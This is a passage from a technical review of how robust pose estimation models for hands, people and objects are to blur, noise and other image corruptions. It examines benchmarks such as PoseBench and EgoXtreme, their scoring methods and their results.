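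average = (errors of hands found + penalties for hands missed) / (all hands).

On ARCTIC, a collection of videos in which people handle objects with both hands, the penalty for each missed hand is about 132 millimetres. WiLoR found 95.1% of the hands, and Wang and colleagues' own system, ViDiHand, found 99.9%. With the penalty, their average errors are almost equal, at 22.0 millimetres for WiLoR and 21.7 for ViDiHand. Without it, the errors are about 16 and 22 millimetres, which puts WiLoR ahead of ViDiHand.

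The difference in which hands each system finds probably does not explain all of that gap. To account for it, ViDiHand would need an error of about 125 millimetres on each of the roughly 5% of hands that only it found, so WiLoR may well be more accurate on the hands that both systems find.

The size of the penalty also matters. Wang and colleagues point out that rotating and scaling the standard hand to fit the missed one would reduce the penalty to between 10 and 25 millimetres, so a miss would hardly count against a model. In the invented example above, a penalty of 132 millimetres raises the average under strong blur to 68, but a penalty of 10 raises it only to 7.25, still below the 8.5 under weak blur.

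*V-JEPA Hand* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) adopted the same scoring and also reports errors over detected hands alone. *ViDiHand2* (2026) includes a comparison on only the hands that all 19 tested methods found. This scores every method on the same hands, but it keeps only 59% of the full set and probably excludes many of the hardest.

#### Newer models and more realistic images

Testers have also moved from painted discs to real obstructions. *Hand3R* (2026) reports separate results for photographs with 50% to 75% of the hand hidden and those with more than 75% hidden. Using real obstructions avoids the problem of discs marking the answer, but the two groups of photographs may also differ in pose and lighting.

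Researchers still test models with artificial changes, and some recent models withstand them well. *ESTHER* (2026) describes a system that reconstructs hands from two-camera video. Under seven changes, including motion blur, sensor noise and poor exposure, its average joint error rose from 17.7 millimetres to at most 18.2. Its developers credit a large pretrained image network, training on heavily altered images, and the use of neighbouring frames, which can supply detail that blur has removed from one frame. MediaPipe Hands could not use neighbouring frames in the 2023 tests because each test image was a single photograph.

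## PoseBench: average accuracy of 60 models at five strengths

PoseBench, which Ma and colleagues released in 2024, measures how much accuracy pose models lose on average when images deteriorate. It covers 60 variants of 15 methods. ViTPose-H, the most accurate on clean photographs of people, scored 78.84 out of 100 on them and 65.02 on altered copies. Ma and colleagues plotted ten representative models at each strength, and every one lost accuracy as the strength rose. These scores are averages over thousands of people, so they do not show whether a model that fails on a person at one strength also fails on that person at every higher strength.

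### Images and transformations

Two earlier benchmarks had applied ImageNet-C's 15 transformations, each at five strengths, to pose estimation. *Pretraining boosts out-of-domain robustness for pose estimation* (Mathis, Biasi and colleagues, 2019) altered 8,114 video frames of 30 racehorses to make Horse-C, a set of over 600,000 test images. Networks first trained to classify ImageNet photographs withstood the changes better than networks trained only on horses. Even on unaltered frames, the weakest pretrained network placed only 64% of keypoints correctly on horses it had not seen in training, compared with 95% on horses it had seen.

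In *When Human Pose Estimation Meets Robustness*, Wang, Jin and colleagues (2021) applied the same method to three collections of photographs of people. They called the altered COCO images COCO-C.

PoseBench uses ten transformations: motion blur, Gaussian noise, impulse noise, pixelation, JPEG compression, fewer colours, brightening, darkening, lower contrast and black masks. It applies each at five strengths to COCO, to OCHuman, whose photographs show people who overlap heavily, and to AP-10K, which shows 54 species of animals. PoseBench calls its altered COCO images COCO-C, a name that another test set shares. The results are most complete for people in COCO, with 46 variants in the main comparison, against seven for OCHuman and four for AP-10K.

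### Average precision and relative robustness

COCO's scoring rules first measure how similar a predicted pose is to a labelled one. The similarity is the average, over all labelled keypoints, of

exp(−d² / (2 · A · k²)),

where d is the distance between the predicted and labelled positions and A is the number of pixels the person covers. The constant k is larger for body parts that annotators find hard to pin down. For a person who covers 10,000 pixels, an error of 10 pixels gives 0.90 for a hip, 0.72 for a wrist and only 0.14 for an eye.

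A predicted pose counts as correct if its similarity reaches a threshold. The scoring program ranks all predicted poses by the model's confidence and works down the list. As it finds more of the labelled people, it records what share of the poses so far are correct. The average of these shares is the average precision. Mean average precision, or mAP, is the average of this score over ten thresholds from 0.50 to 0.95.

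To compare models that start from different clean scores, Ma and colleagues use relative robustness. If M₀ is a model's mAP on clean images and M₁ to M₅ are its scores at the five strengths of one transformation, their formula simplifies to

RR = (M₁ + M₂ + M₃ + M₄ + M₅) / (5 · M₀).

Averaging this over the ten transformations gives the mean relative robustness. For ViTPose-H on COCO it is 65.02/78.84, or 82.5%.

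A model can have high relative robustness simply because its score on clean images is low. On OCHuman, ViTPose-H has a relative robustness of 94.7%, but its score on the altered images is 64.28, slightly lower than on COCO. The ratio is high because the clean score on OCHuman is only 67.85.

### Results by transformation

The next table gives the relative robustness of ViTPose-B, a smaller version of the same model, as a percentage.

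| Transformation | COCO | OCHuman | AP-10K (animals) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motion blur | 57 | 92 | 82 |
| Gaussian noise | 75 | 89 | 77 |
| Impulse noise | 75 | 89 | 77 |
| Pixelation | 84 | 98 | 96 |
| JPEG compression | 81 | 97 | 92 |
| Fewer colours | 84 | 90 | 84 |
| Brightening | 95 | 97 | 96 |
| Darkening | 73 | 89 | 73 |
| Lower contrast | 77 | 88 | 63 |
| Masks | 83 | 99 | 86 |

Motion blur did the most harm on average across the models tested on COCO, followed by the two kinds of noise. The order is different for the strongest models. ViTPose-H scored 46.43 under motion blur, 59.81 under darkening and 64.71 under Gaussian noise. Larger networks are much more robust to noise but hardly more robust to blur. From the smallest ViTPose to the largest, relative robustness rises from 72% to 82% under Gaussian noise and only from 57% to 59% under motion blur. This may be because a long blur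 destroys detail that no network can recover.

Low contrast reduced the animal models' accuracy most. The weakest of the four, SimpleBaseline with a 50-layer network, fell from 68.06 to 29.17. Ma and colleagues point out that many animals have coats of a single colour similar to their surroundings. They also use the uniform coats to explain why pixelation and JPEG compression did little harm.

PoseBench suggests that the pictures in OCHuman are already so hard that some extra damage makes little difference. The size of the people may also matter. The masks on OCHuman are 20 to 40 pixels wide, compared with 5 to 25 on COCO, yet they lower ViTPose-B's score by about 1% instead of 17%. This would make sense if people take up more of the picture in OCHuman, in which case the same blur or pixelation would also do less harm to them.

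### A rising failure rate without nested failures

Suppose a tester runs a model on 100 images, first with weak blur and then with strong blur. The model fails on 20 images with weak blur and 30 with strong blur, and 14 images are in both groups.

| | Pass under strong blur | Fail under strong blur | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass under weak blur | 64 | 16 | 80 |
| Fail under weak blur | 6 | 14 | 20 |
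| Total | 70 | 30 | 100 |

The failure rate rises from 20% under weak blur to 30% under strong blur, as in PoseBench, where accuracy falls as strength increases. But testing only with strong blur would miss 6 of the 20 images that fail under weak blur.

The two failure rates alone put only loose limits on the overlap. If a share p of the images fails under weak blur and a share q under strong blur, the share that fails under both lies between

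max(0, p + q − 1) and min(p, q).

If 20 of 100 images fail under weak blur and 30 fail under strong blur, anywhere from 0 to 20 can fail under both, so the strong test might catch all of the weak failures or none. Some overlap is guaranteed only when the two failure rates add up to more than 100%. If 60 images failed under weak blur and 80 under strong blur, at least 40 would have to fail under both, and the strong test would catch at least two thirds of the weak failures. Falling averages in PoseBench are therefore compatible with the results of Duran and colleagues, who found that most but not all failures under a short blur recurred under a longer one.

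Mean average precision is even less informative about individual images than a failure rate, because it depends on how the model ranks its poses by confidence. Suppose a photograph shows one person, and the model returns a correct pose for that person and a false one on a coat rack. If the model is more confident about the coat rack, the average precision for this photograph is 0.5. If blur lowers that confidence below the confidence for the real person without moving any keypoints, the score rises to 1.

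PoseBench's averaging could also hide reversals within a single transformation. Its tables average over the five strengths, and its level-by-level curves average over the ten transformations. If the average score for JPEG compression fell from level 1 to level 2 and recovered at level 3, neither the tables nor the curves would show it. Anyone who ran the benchmark would already have the outputs needed to check for such reversals and for the nesting of failures, because every image goes through every level.

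### Improvements that fail on altered images

Ma and colleagues report that models' accuracy on clean images correlates strongly with their accuracy on altered ones, but there are exceptions even among their averages. Top-down models resize the image of each person to a fixed input size, and the next table compares inputs of 256 × 192 pixels with inputs of 384 × 288.

| Model | Clean, small input | Clean, large input | Altered, small input | Altered, large input |
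|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleBaseline, 50 layers | 71.82 | 73.06 | 52.32 | 51.16 |
| SimpleBaseline, 152 layers | 73.59 | 75.07 | 54.84 | 55.28 |
| HRNet-W32 | 74.90 | 76.09 | 56.33 | 57.25 |
| HRNet-W48 | 75.58 | 76.71 | 57.52 | 57.68 |

Ma and colleagues conclude that a larger input raises the score on both clean and altered images. But for the 50-layer SimpleBaseline, a larger input raised the clean score by 1.24 points and lowered the altered score by 1.16.

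Wang and colleagues' 2021 results suggest where such losses come from. When they enlarged HRNet-W32's input in the same way, its average score over all 15 transformations rose from 53.0 to 53.7, but its score fell from 59.4 to 58.1 under pixelation and from 56.9 to 55.8 under JPEG compression. A larger input probably preserves more of the blocks and false edges that a smaller one would smooth away.

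A larger network can have the same effect. In PoseBench, the bottom-up system DEKR scored 68.64 on clean images with the HRNet-W32 network and 71.37 with the larger HRNet-W48, but its score under pixelation fell from 44.85 to 41.79.

Ma and colleagues also conclude that models which output coordinates directly resist masks better than models which output a map of likely positions. Of the two coordinate models they tested, only Poseur fits this conclusion. It scored 67.99 under masks, while ViTPose-B, which uses the same type of network, scored 62.90. The best version of PRTR, the other coordinate model, scored 58.75, lower than every version of ViTPose.

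### Person boxes from clean images

A benchmark can compute the person boxes for a top-down model from either the clean image or the altered one. Boxes from the clean image give the model everyone's location, even if the blur is so strong that a detector would find nobody in the altered image.

In the 2021 benchmark, Wang and colleagues gave all their top-down models the boxes that HRNet's developers had used. Those boxes are older than the altered images, so they must come from the clean ones. Ma and colleagues write only that they used public models and settings and don't specify the boxes, but comparing the scores for HRNet-W32 gives a good indication of which boxes they used.

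| Transformation | Wang and colleagues | Ma and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| None | 74.4 | 74.9 |
| Motion blur | 43.5 | 43.3 |
| Gaussian noise | 51.3 | 50.9 |
| Impulse noise | 52.6 | 52.1 |
| Lower contrast | 54.1 | 54.9 |
| Pixelation | 59.4 | 58.5 |
| JPEG compression | 56.9 | 56.5 |

No pair of scores differs by more than a point. If Ma and colleagues had run a person detector on the altered images, the people it missed should have brought the PoseBench scores well below the 2021 values. PoseBench therefore very probably also used boxes from clean images.

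The comparison also suggests that PoseBench listed the wrong settings for its Gaussian noise. Noise at those settings would be barely noticeable, but the noise PoseBench added lowered HRNet-W32's score by about a third, just as in 2021. PoseBench probably used the much stronger noise of the ImageNet-C code.

Top-down models have an advantage because they receive boxes marking each person in the clean image, while bottom-up models have to find people in the altered one. Among the seven PoseBench systems built on the same HRNet-W32 network, the four top-down ones kept 71% to 75% of their scores on clean images, and the three bottom-up ones kept 65% to 66%. The boxes may not explain the whole gap, because top-down systems also enlarge a small person to fill the input, while bottom-up systems process the whole photograph at once.

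To separate these causes, a tester would have to rerun the top-down systems with boxes computed on the altered images. *Unified Category-Level Object Detection and Pose Estimation from RGB Images* (2025) made that comparison for systems that estimate object pose.

### Training on transformed images

The obvious remedy is to train a model on altered images, as Ma and colleagues did with ViTPose-B. They used four groups of changes that roughly match the groups in the test. The columns show the average score on clean images and on each group of altered images.

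| Changes added in training | Clean | Blur and noise | Compression and colour | Lighting | Masks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.8 | 52.5 | 63.0 | 61.9 | 62.9 |
| Blur and noise | 75.8 | 53.8 | 63.5 | 62.2 | 63.2 |
| Compression and colour | 76.1 | 53.9 | 63.9 | 63.3 | 64.2 |
| Lighting | 75.8 | 53.7 | 64.1 | 64.2 | 64.1 |
| Masks | 75.8 | 53.1 | 63.6 | 62.7 | 67.0 |
| All four | 75.8 | 55.5 | 65.0 | 65.4 | 67.3 |

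Using all four groups raised the average over the ten transformations from 59.50 to 62.49 without lowering the clean score. This increase is about 70% of the gain from switching to the next larger model, ViTPose-L, which scored 63.83. Adding more labelled photographs from other collections gave a smaller gain of at most 1.4 points.

Training with masks helped mainly against masks, but the other benefits were less specific. Models trained on compression and colour changes did just as well on blur and noise as models trained on them. Differences of a tenth of a point may be due to chance, so the safest reading is that variety itself helped.

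Wang and colleagues found a less welcome side effect when they trained HRNet-W32 on four of the 15 test transformations: Gaussian noise, out-of-focus blur, snow and lower contrast. They compared this with standard training and with their own method, AdvMix, which does not train on the test transformations. In AdvMix, a second network blends altered copies of each training photograph, pixel by pixel, to make the pose model's error as large as possible, and the pose model trains on the blends. A frozen copy of the pose model, already trained on clean images, keeps the one in training from drifting too far. These tests used labelled boxes.

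| Test images | Standard training | Training on four test transformations | AdvMix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 76.6 | 75.4 | 77.1 |
| Gaussian noise (in training) | 51.1 | 58.7 | 54.7 |
| Impulse noise | 52.5 | 59.7 | 56.7 |
| Out-of-focus blur (in training) | 46.7 | 55.0 | 50.4 |
| Motion blur | 43.4 | 44.3 | 44.2 |
| Fog | 66.2 | 65.8 | 68.2 |
| JPEG compression | 57.1 | 52.2 | 61.5 |
| Average of all 15 | 53.3 | 56.2 | 55.9 |

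Training on one kind of noise also helped with another, but training on out-of-focus blur hardly helped with motion blur. The score under JPEG compression fell by almost five points, although the overall average rose by three. A developer who checked only the average would miss this drop, and compressed images are far more common than snowy ones. AdvMix had a slightly lower average but improved the JPEG score by more than four points.

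Neither team reported how training changed the results for individual images. Training could raise the average by fixing failures at every strength, or by fixing more failures than it causes.

### Newer models

Models have improved since PoseBench, but they still lose a good part of their accuracy on altered images. In *SDPose*, Liang, He and colleagues (2025) compared their own model, built on the image generator Stable Diffusion, with two versions of Sapiens, a family of large networks trained on images of people. For each COCO photograph, they picked one of 13 transformations at random and applied it at level 3. The body score covers COCO's 17 keypoints, and the whole-body score covers the extended set of 133.

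| Model | Body, clean | Body, altered | Whole body, clean | Whole body, altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sapiens-1B | 82.1 | 68.6 | 72.7 | 48.4 |
| Sapiens-2B | 82.2 | 70.3 | 74.4 | 52.8 |
| SDPose | 81.2 | 70.1 | 72.8 | 54.3 |

The models lost 14% to 16% of their body score but 25% to 33% of their whole-body score. Accuracy falls most for small parts such as fingers, so a body benchmark like PoseBench probably underestimates the losses in applications such as sign language.

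These figures aren't directly comparable with PoseBench's, because PoseBench uses five strengths and a different mix of transformations. Liang and colleagues also reused the labelled boxes, so their models did not have to find the people in the altered pictures. Each photograph appears with only one change at one strength, so their test can't show how the effect of a change grows with its strength.

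Benitez-Garcia and Takahashi tested six hand systems on naturally blurred video. These systems had to find the hands as well as place keypoints on them, and their ranking depended on the measure. WiLoR was the best at finding hands but second to last at placing keypoints. MediaPipe Hands placed keypoints most accurately but confused left and right hands far more often than some of the other systems.

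## Object pose: corrupting the detector and the pose stage separately

Object pose estimation means finding where an object is in three-dimensional space and which way it faces. Most systems work in two stages, like the top-down systems for people. A detector finds the object, and a pose model then receives the cropped region.

In *Unified Category-Level Object Detection and Pose Estimation from RGB Images*, Fischer, Zhang and Ilg ran each system twice to measure how much an altered image harms each stage. In one run, they gave the detector the clean image and corrupted only the crop it passed to the pose stage. In the other, they corrupted the whole image before detection, which affected both stages.

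### Losses with and without a clean detection

The test used REAL275, which has about 2,750 test photographs of objects such as mugs, cans and laptops. The eight transformations were two kinds of noise, two kinds of blur (neither was motion blur), JPEG compression, elastic distortion, frost and fog. Three two-stage systems, OLD-Net, DMSR and LaPose, shared the detector Mask R-CNN. The fourth system was the researchers' own single-stage model, which matches the whole image against simple 3D templates and needs no separate detector.

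Under the loosest measure, NIoU25, a prediction is correct if the predicted and true 3D boxes around an object share at least 25% of the total volume they cover together. The measure ignores absolute size, because a small mug nearby and a large one further away can look the same in a single photograph. The losses below are percentages of each system's clean score.

| System | Clean score | Loss with corrupted crop | Loss with corrupted image |
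|---|---|---|---|
| OLD-Net | 35.4 | 14.4% | 28.0% |
| DMSR | 57.2 | 3.3% | 13.8% |
| LaPose | 70.7 | 9.3% | 22.9% |
| Single-stage model | 71.6 | – | 11.0% |

The 22.9% for LaPose is probably too high. The supplement lists LaPose's scores for the eight transformations, which average 56.7, not the published 54.5. Counting frost twice and leaving out fog gives exactly 54.5, and the same substitution reproduces LaPose's published averages on all ten other measures. The correct loss is therefore about 19.8%.

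With that correction, LaPose lost 6.6 points when only the crop was corrupted and another 7.5 when the detector's input was corrupted too. DMSR lost 1.9 points and then another 6.0. By this calculation, about half of LaPose's loss and three quarters of DMSR's came from the detector.

These shares depend on which stage is corrupted first. Suppose corrupted crops make the pose model fail on 30 of 100 objects, the detector misses 25 objects in the corrupted images, and 20 objects are in both groups, so 35 objects fail in total. Corrupting the crop first, as Fischer, Zhang and Ilg did, attributes 5 failures to the detector, while corrupting the detector's input first attributes 25 to it. They did not test detection on the corrupted image with a clean crop for the pose model, which would show how much the order changes their results.

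The result also depends on the measure. A stricter one requires the rotation to be within 5 degrees and the position within a fifth of the object's size. On this measure, LaPose's score fell from 15.7 to 11.2 with corrupted crops and to about 11.6 with corrupted images, so making the detector's task harder did not lower the score further. The objects that the detector missed were probably ones whose pose LaPose would have got wrong anyway.

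#### Results for each transformation

The average over eight transformations hides large differences in which stage suffers. The next table gives the points that LaPose lost on NIoU25.

| Transformation | Corrupted crop | Corrupted image |
|---|---|---|
| Speckle noise | 8.5 | 14.0 |
| Gaussian noise | 8.1 | 18.5 |
| Gaussian blur | 8.9 | 12.5 |
| Out-of-focus blur | 9.9 | 16.6 |
| JPEG compression | 12.4 | 13.4 |
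| Elastic distortion | 1.6 | 12.1 |
| Frost | 2.7 | 21.3 |
| Fog | 0.4 | 3.8 |

Frost did little harm to LaPose when only the pose model's input was corrupted, but great harm when the detector's input was corrupted too. JPEG compression did nearly all its damage in the pose stage. Making LaPose robust to frost would therefore require a better detector, which would hardly help with compressed images.

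DMSR scored 50.6 when only the crops were JPEG-compressed and 51.3 when the full images were, so corrupting both stages did slightly less harm than corrupting the pose stage alone. This is probably because the pose model received different pixels in the two runs, since JPEG's 8-by-8 blocks start at the corner of the image being compressed and the compression strength varied from image to image. Compression is unlikely to have improved the detector.

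A few scores were higher on corrupted images than on clean ones. Gaussian blur raised the share of DMSR's boxes that passed a 50% overlap threshold from 38.4 to 40.4, although its score at the 25% threshold fell from 57.2 to 54.3. OLD-Net's score at 50% rose from 11.4 to 12.4 under JPEG compression. If the clean image counts as strength zero, these effects are non-monotonic on average, though differences this small may be due to chance.

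Fischer, Zhang and Ilg conclude that their single-stage model is much more robust than the two-stage systems. This holds for most transformations but not for fog, which lowered their model's score by 12.7 points and LaPose's by only 3.8. At the strictest overlap threshold, 75%, LaPose's corrected loss is about 18.5%, compared with 21.7% for the single-stage model. The single-stage model also computes poses differently, so the lack of a detector may not explain all of its advantage.

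The strength of the changes varied between images and the results combine all strengths, so the experiment can't show whether a weaker change ever did more harm than a stronger one. The scores also don't show which photographs failed in each run, so it is unknown how much the two stages' failures overlap.

*UniPose9D* (2026) describes a more controlled way to test a pose stage on the same photographs. Its developers shrank or enlarged the object's outline by 10% of the radius of a circle with the same area, instead of corrupting the image to cause detector errors. For an object that covers 10,000 pixels, the change is about 5.6 pixels. The tester then knows exactly how large the error is, but this method leaves out objects that the detector misses altogether.

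### Real motion blur in EgoXtreme

For *EgoXtreme*, Yoon, Han and colleagues (2026) filmed difficult conditions instead of simulating them. Fifteen people wore camera glasses while they swung rackets and bats, worked with tools, or searched for emergency equipment. The almost 13 hours of recordings include dim light, flashing beacons and smoke from a fog machine. A separate camera system measured the true poses using reflective markers on the glasses and the 13 objects.

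The researchers tested three pose models that can handle objects absent from their training data if given a 3D model of each object. A pose counts as correct if the average distance between points on the object's surface and their true positions is at most 30% of the object's diameter. To test the pose models alone, the researchers supplied the true box around each object. They then repeated the test using the detector CNOS instead. The table gives the percentage of correct poses in ordinary light without smoke.

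| Setting | Object speed (m/s) | Camera speed (m/s) | GigaPose, true box | GigaPose, detector | PicoPose, true box | PicoPose, detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maintenance | 0.09 | 0.03 | 62.8 | 33.8 | 76.8 | 41.3 |
| Emergency | 0.10 | 0.47 | 46.3 | 34.5 | 67.8 | 18.2 |
| Sports | 1.37 | 0.40 | 24.6 | 9.4 | 24.6 | 8.7 |

In the emergency setting, PicoPose beat GigaPose by more than 21 points when given true boxes but trailed it by 16 points when the detector supplied them. A developer who tested only the pose stage would therefore have chosen the wrong model for the complete system.

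The third model, FoundPose, did better in the emergency setting with the detector (16.9%) than with true boxes (12.9%). CNOS finds an object's outline as well as its position, which may have helped FoundPose ignore the background. Replacing the detector's output with true boxes therefore does not always give an upper limit on accuracy.

Both GigaPose and PicoPose did worst in sport, where the objects moved fastest. At 1.37 metres per second, a racket travels 1.4 centimetres during an exposure of a hundredth of a second. But the settings differ in more than blur. The objects are different, and the edge of the picture often cuts off part of a bat or racket.

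The blurred frames still contain enough information to estimate pose accurately. GDRNPP, a model trained for the specific object, found 96.5% of tennis-racket poses in ordinary light and 93.6% in poor light, while GigaPose, a general-purpose model, found 59.2% and 52.0%. The low scores in sport are therefore due to the limits of the general-purpose models at least as much as to lost detail.

Yoon and colleagues did not grade the frames by blur, and no frame appears both with and without a given disturbance. In the emergency setting, for example, PicoPose scored 72.8% in smoke and 67.8% without it, in ordinary light and with true boxes. The two scores come from different recordings, so they don't show that smoke helps.

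#### Restoring the image first

Yoon and colleagues tested whether sharpening, brightening or clearing the image before estimating the pose helps PicoPose. They used one existing restoration network for each kind of disturbance. The percentages again use the 30% limit and are averaged over all lighting conditions.

| Preparation | Sports | Maintenance | Emergency |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 23.0 | 63.3 | 51.7 |
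| Deblurring | 22.2 | 57.6 | 45.5 |
| Brightening | 22.1 | 58.1 | 46.8 |
| Haze removal | – | 57.7 | 37.7 |
| Deblurring and brightening | 21.0 | 53.3 | 43.7 |

Every kind of restoration lowered the score, even where the result looked better to a person. Deblurring did more harm in the slow maintenance scenes than in sport. There was less blur to remove there, so the network had more opportunity to damage details that were already sharp. (The low scores in sport also left less to lose.)

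*SSMB* (2026), a paper on finding distinctive image points such as corners, attributes these problems to false details that deblurring networks add, especially when the blur is severe. A pose model may mistake a false edge for the object's edge, so adding a deblurring stage to a system can introduce new errors.

In an earlier study of object detection, *Improved Handling of Motion Blur in Online Object Detection*, Sayed and Brostow (2020) deblurred images before passing them to a standard detector. This raised the detector's score from 24.4 to 31.8 on REDS, a dataset with partly simulated blur, but barely changed it on RealBlur, where the blur is real (29.0 before and 28.8 after).

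On GoPro, whose blur comes from high-speed video, deblurring cut the score from 19.6 to 2.2. But it also cut the score on GoPro's sharp images from 35.9 to 10.6, and it helped on a second test set that the researchers made from GoPro frames. The drop on GoPro may therefore reflect a problem with how they processed the GoPro set more than a general effect of deblurring.

Newer methods may do better. *RealVDeblur* (2026) includes examples in which deblurring a video gives sharper and more complete depth maps, which record the distance to each point in the scene. It also includes examples in which the method distorts small text under moderate blur and can't restore foliage under extreme blur. These are selected examples, so they don't show how often deblurring helps.

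#### Tracking from frame to frame

In video, the object's pose in one frame can also help estimate its pose in the next. Yoon and colleagues compared running GigaPose on each frame separately with several ways of using the previous frame. Direct tracking starts from the previous pose. Hybrid tracking uses the previous pose only when it seems likely to help, based on GigaPose's confidence score for the current frame. The table gives the percentage of correct poses in ordinary light.

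| Object | Each frame separately | Direct tracking | Hybrid tracking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Table-tennis racket | 17.8 | 5.2 | 19.1 |
| Tennis racket | 59.2 | 23.6 | 58.7 |
| Baseball bat | 63.9 | 24.6 | 67.9 |
| Golf club | 8.3 | 3.9 | 15.5 |
| Hockey stick | 16.3 | 15.4 | 22.4 |
| Fire extinguisher | 51.5 | 25.6 | 56.2 |
| First-aid kit | 26.6 | 24.5 | 40.5 |
| Torch | 25.2 | 17.2 | 28.8 |

Direct tracking was worse for every object. At 30 frames a second, an object in the sports scenes moves about 4.6 centimetres between frames on average, so the pose from the previous frame is a poor starting point. Hybrid tracking was better than processing each frame separately for seven of the eight objects, and for the same seven in poor light.

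The gains depend on an informative confidence score, and a threshold on that score can change the output abruptly, as in MediaPipe Holistic.

### Simulated blur as a substitute for camera blur

EgoXtreme has no simulated versions of its frames, so it can't show directly whether artificial blur would cause the same failures. *Realistic Blur Synthesis for Learning Image Deblurring* (2022) identifies four main differences in how real and artificial blur arise: broken motion paths, overexposed pixels, noise and the camera's own processing.

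When a program simulates blur by averaging video frames, a fast object can appear as a row of separate copies instead of a smooth streak, because the camera records nothing between frames. A straight-line kernel avoids these gaps, but it blurs the whole picture by the same amount. In a real photo, a swung racket may blur while the wall behind it stays sharp.

Overexposure makes real motion blur look very different from blur added to a stored image around lamps and reflections. If a lamp one pixel wide is ten times as bright as the camera can record, and the camera moves by 5 pixels during the exposure, each pixel along the lamp's path receives a fifth of its light. That is still twice the maximum, so the photograph shows a white streak with a value of 255 against a black background. A program that blurs the stored image starts from 255, because the file has lost the lamp's true brightness,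 and produces a dim streak with a value of 51.

Simulated blur also removes noise that a real blurred photograph would contain. Averaging nine pixels reduces independent noise to a third of its original level. In a camera, the light is already blurred when it reaches the sensor, and noise is added afterwards. A noise-sensitive model could therefore do better on simulated blur than on real blur.

Real blur also makes the correct answer harder to define. With a centred artificial blur, the object stays where it was in the clean image. A moving object has no single position during an exposure, so testers have to choose the moment that defines its correct position. Yoon and colleagues corrected timing differences of a few milliseconds by hand. At the average object speed in the sports scenes, an error of 5 milliseconds would shift the ground-truth position by 7 millimetres.

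An off-centre artificial blur kernel creates a similar mismatch. Sayed and Brostow found that detectors trained with such kernels scored up to 8 to 10 points lower under the most severe blur than detectors trained with centred ones. They point out that the straight-line blur in ImageNet-C and in a benchmark derived from it uses off-centre kernels.

The strength of real blur is also hard to measure, and comparisons of it may rest on a person's judgement. For *Retrieval Robust to Object Motion Blur* (2024), researchers filmed 35 objects at 240 frames a second and averaged up to 200 frames at a time to produce blurred images. The formula they had used to grade blur in computer-generated images did not work for these recordings, so they sorted 13,093 images into six levels by eye, guided by how far the object had moved relative to its size.

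Despite these differences, simulated changes can help developers compare models. *The Many Faces of Robustness* (2020) reports that every training method that helped classifiers on ImageNet-C also helped on real blurry photographs. In Sayed and Brostow's tests, training on simulated blur raised the detection score on RealBlur from 29.0 to 35.6, far above the score with deblurring.

How closely scores under simulated changes match those under real conditions varies with the type of change. In *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?*, Agnihotri, Schader and colleagues (2025) tested models that label every pixel of a street scene. Across models, the average score under 15 simulated changes had a correlation of 0.76 with the score in real bad weather and darkness (1 would be perfect). The correlation was 0.87 for snow alone, but only 0.35 for fog and 0.27 between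 artificial brightness changes and real night scenes.

That study used only one corruption strength, and its real photographs had no category for motion blur. Even a high correlation between average scores would not mean that the same images fail or that errors grow with strength in the same way.

*SenseShift6D* (2025) uses real image changes instead of simulated ones. It keeps an object in the same pose and varies the lighting and the camera's exposure and gain, with up to 1,380 combinations per pose. A tester could use these images to follow one scene through changes of increasing strength and check whether the failure sets are nested. But a longer exposure of a motionless object produces no motion blur, so this approach can't answer the question for blur.

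### Perturbed joints and re-processed images

It is also possible to test a pose model separately from the program that uses its output. *RSC-GestureNet* (Li, Gao and Fu, 2026) does this for a system that recognises the hand signals of Chinese traffic police. MediaPipe extracts the officer's joints from each video frame, and a second model identifies the signal from the latest 32 frames, or about two seconds of video.

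In the main robustness test, the researchers altered the data extracted from the video, not the video itself. They moved joints at random, replaced some with unreliable ones, lowered the confidence values, suppressed the arms, skipped frames, smoothed the movement and rounded the numbers. They tested each of these seven changes at three strengths. The average score, which gives every signal equal weight, fell from 91.7 on clean data to 91.5, 91.2 and 90.2 at those strengths.

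Randomly displacing the joints tests the gesture model on its own, much as corrupting only the crop tests an object-pose model on its own. The test is also easy to repeat, because every gesture model receives the same altered joints. But it can't show what blur does to MediaPipe. It also poorly imitates what happens when tracking loses an arm, because the elbow and wrist may then both be missing for many frames in a row.

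Li and colleagues therefore added a smaller test in which they darkened or blurred the video frames and ran MediaPipe again. The system scored 81.0 in low light and 88.0 under motion blur, averaged over three strengths. The test covered only 600 frames from each of three videos, and the paper doesn't report a score for the same frames without these changes, so the gap between 88.0 and the 91.7 on the full test set could come from the blur or from harder videos.

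The ranking of the gesture models also changed slightly. The two versions of ST-GCN, an older model, had the lowest average scores when the researchers altered the joint data. On the blurred video, ST-GCN scored highest for the signals that a vehicle would receive, with 88.3 against 88.1 for RSC-GestureNet. A difference that small on three videos does not show that ST-GCN is better, but it gives little reason to assume that a model that handles altered joints well will also handle blurred images well.

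## Resolution, aliasing and coordinate rounding inside a single network

Even in a single neural network, a stronger image change can do less harm than a weaker one. Shrinking an image can create false patterns that a slight blur would have prevented. A network can also work best at an image size other than the one used in training, and rounding can exaggerate a small shift in a keypoint while hiding a larger one. Researchers have measured how much rounding hurts pose models. The effects of false patterns and image size on pose are less certain, because the experiments described here tested them on classifiers, which name what a picture shows.

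### False patterns from shrinking

The quickest way to shrink an image to a quarter of its width is to keep only every fourth pixel in each row. Broad shapes survive this, but a fine pattern turns into a coarser one that was never in the picture. This effect, called aliasing, also makes wheels in films seem to turn backwards, because the camera records too few moments of each turn.

In the earlier example, the hand's four fingers look like stripes that repeat every 5 pixels, with brightness values between 28 and 228. If a program keeps only every fourth pixel, starting in the middle of a light stripe, the values are 228, 159, 47, 47, 159 and then 228 again. The pattern in the smaller image repeats every 5 pixels, or 20 pixels of the original, so the four fingers appear as one broad stripe. In general, a program that keeps every s-th pixel correctly reproduces only patterns that repeat over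 more than 2s pixels.

Blurring the image before shrinking it weakens the false stripe exactly as much as it weakens the fingers' own stripes, so a horizontal blur of length 5 removes the false stripe, and a slightly longer blur brings some of it back. The blur of length 5 replaces a misleading shape with plain grey, though it doesn't restore the fingers. A model might therefore do better with this blur than with none.

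Well-designed programs smooth an image before shrinking it, but pose software may smooth it only slightly. *The Devil is in the Details* (Huang, Zhu and colleagues, 2019) describes how such software fills each pixel of the network's input by finding the matching point in the photograph and mixing the pixels immediately around it. If a person is about 1,000 pixels tall and the input is 256 pixels high, this method skips roughly half of the rows and columns. In the example with the fingers, the false stripe would keep at least 81% of its contrast.

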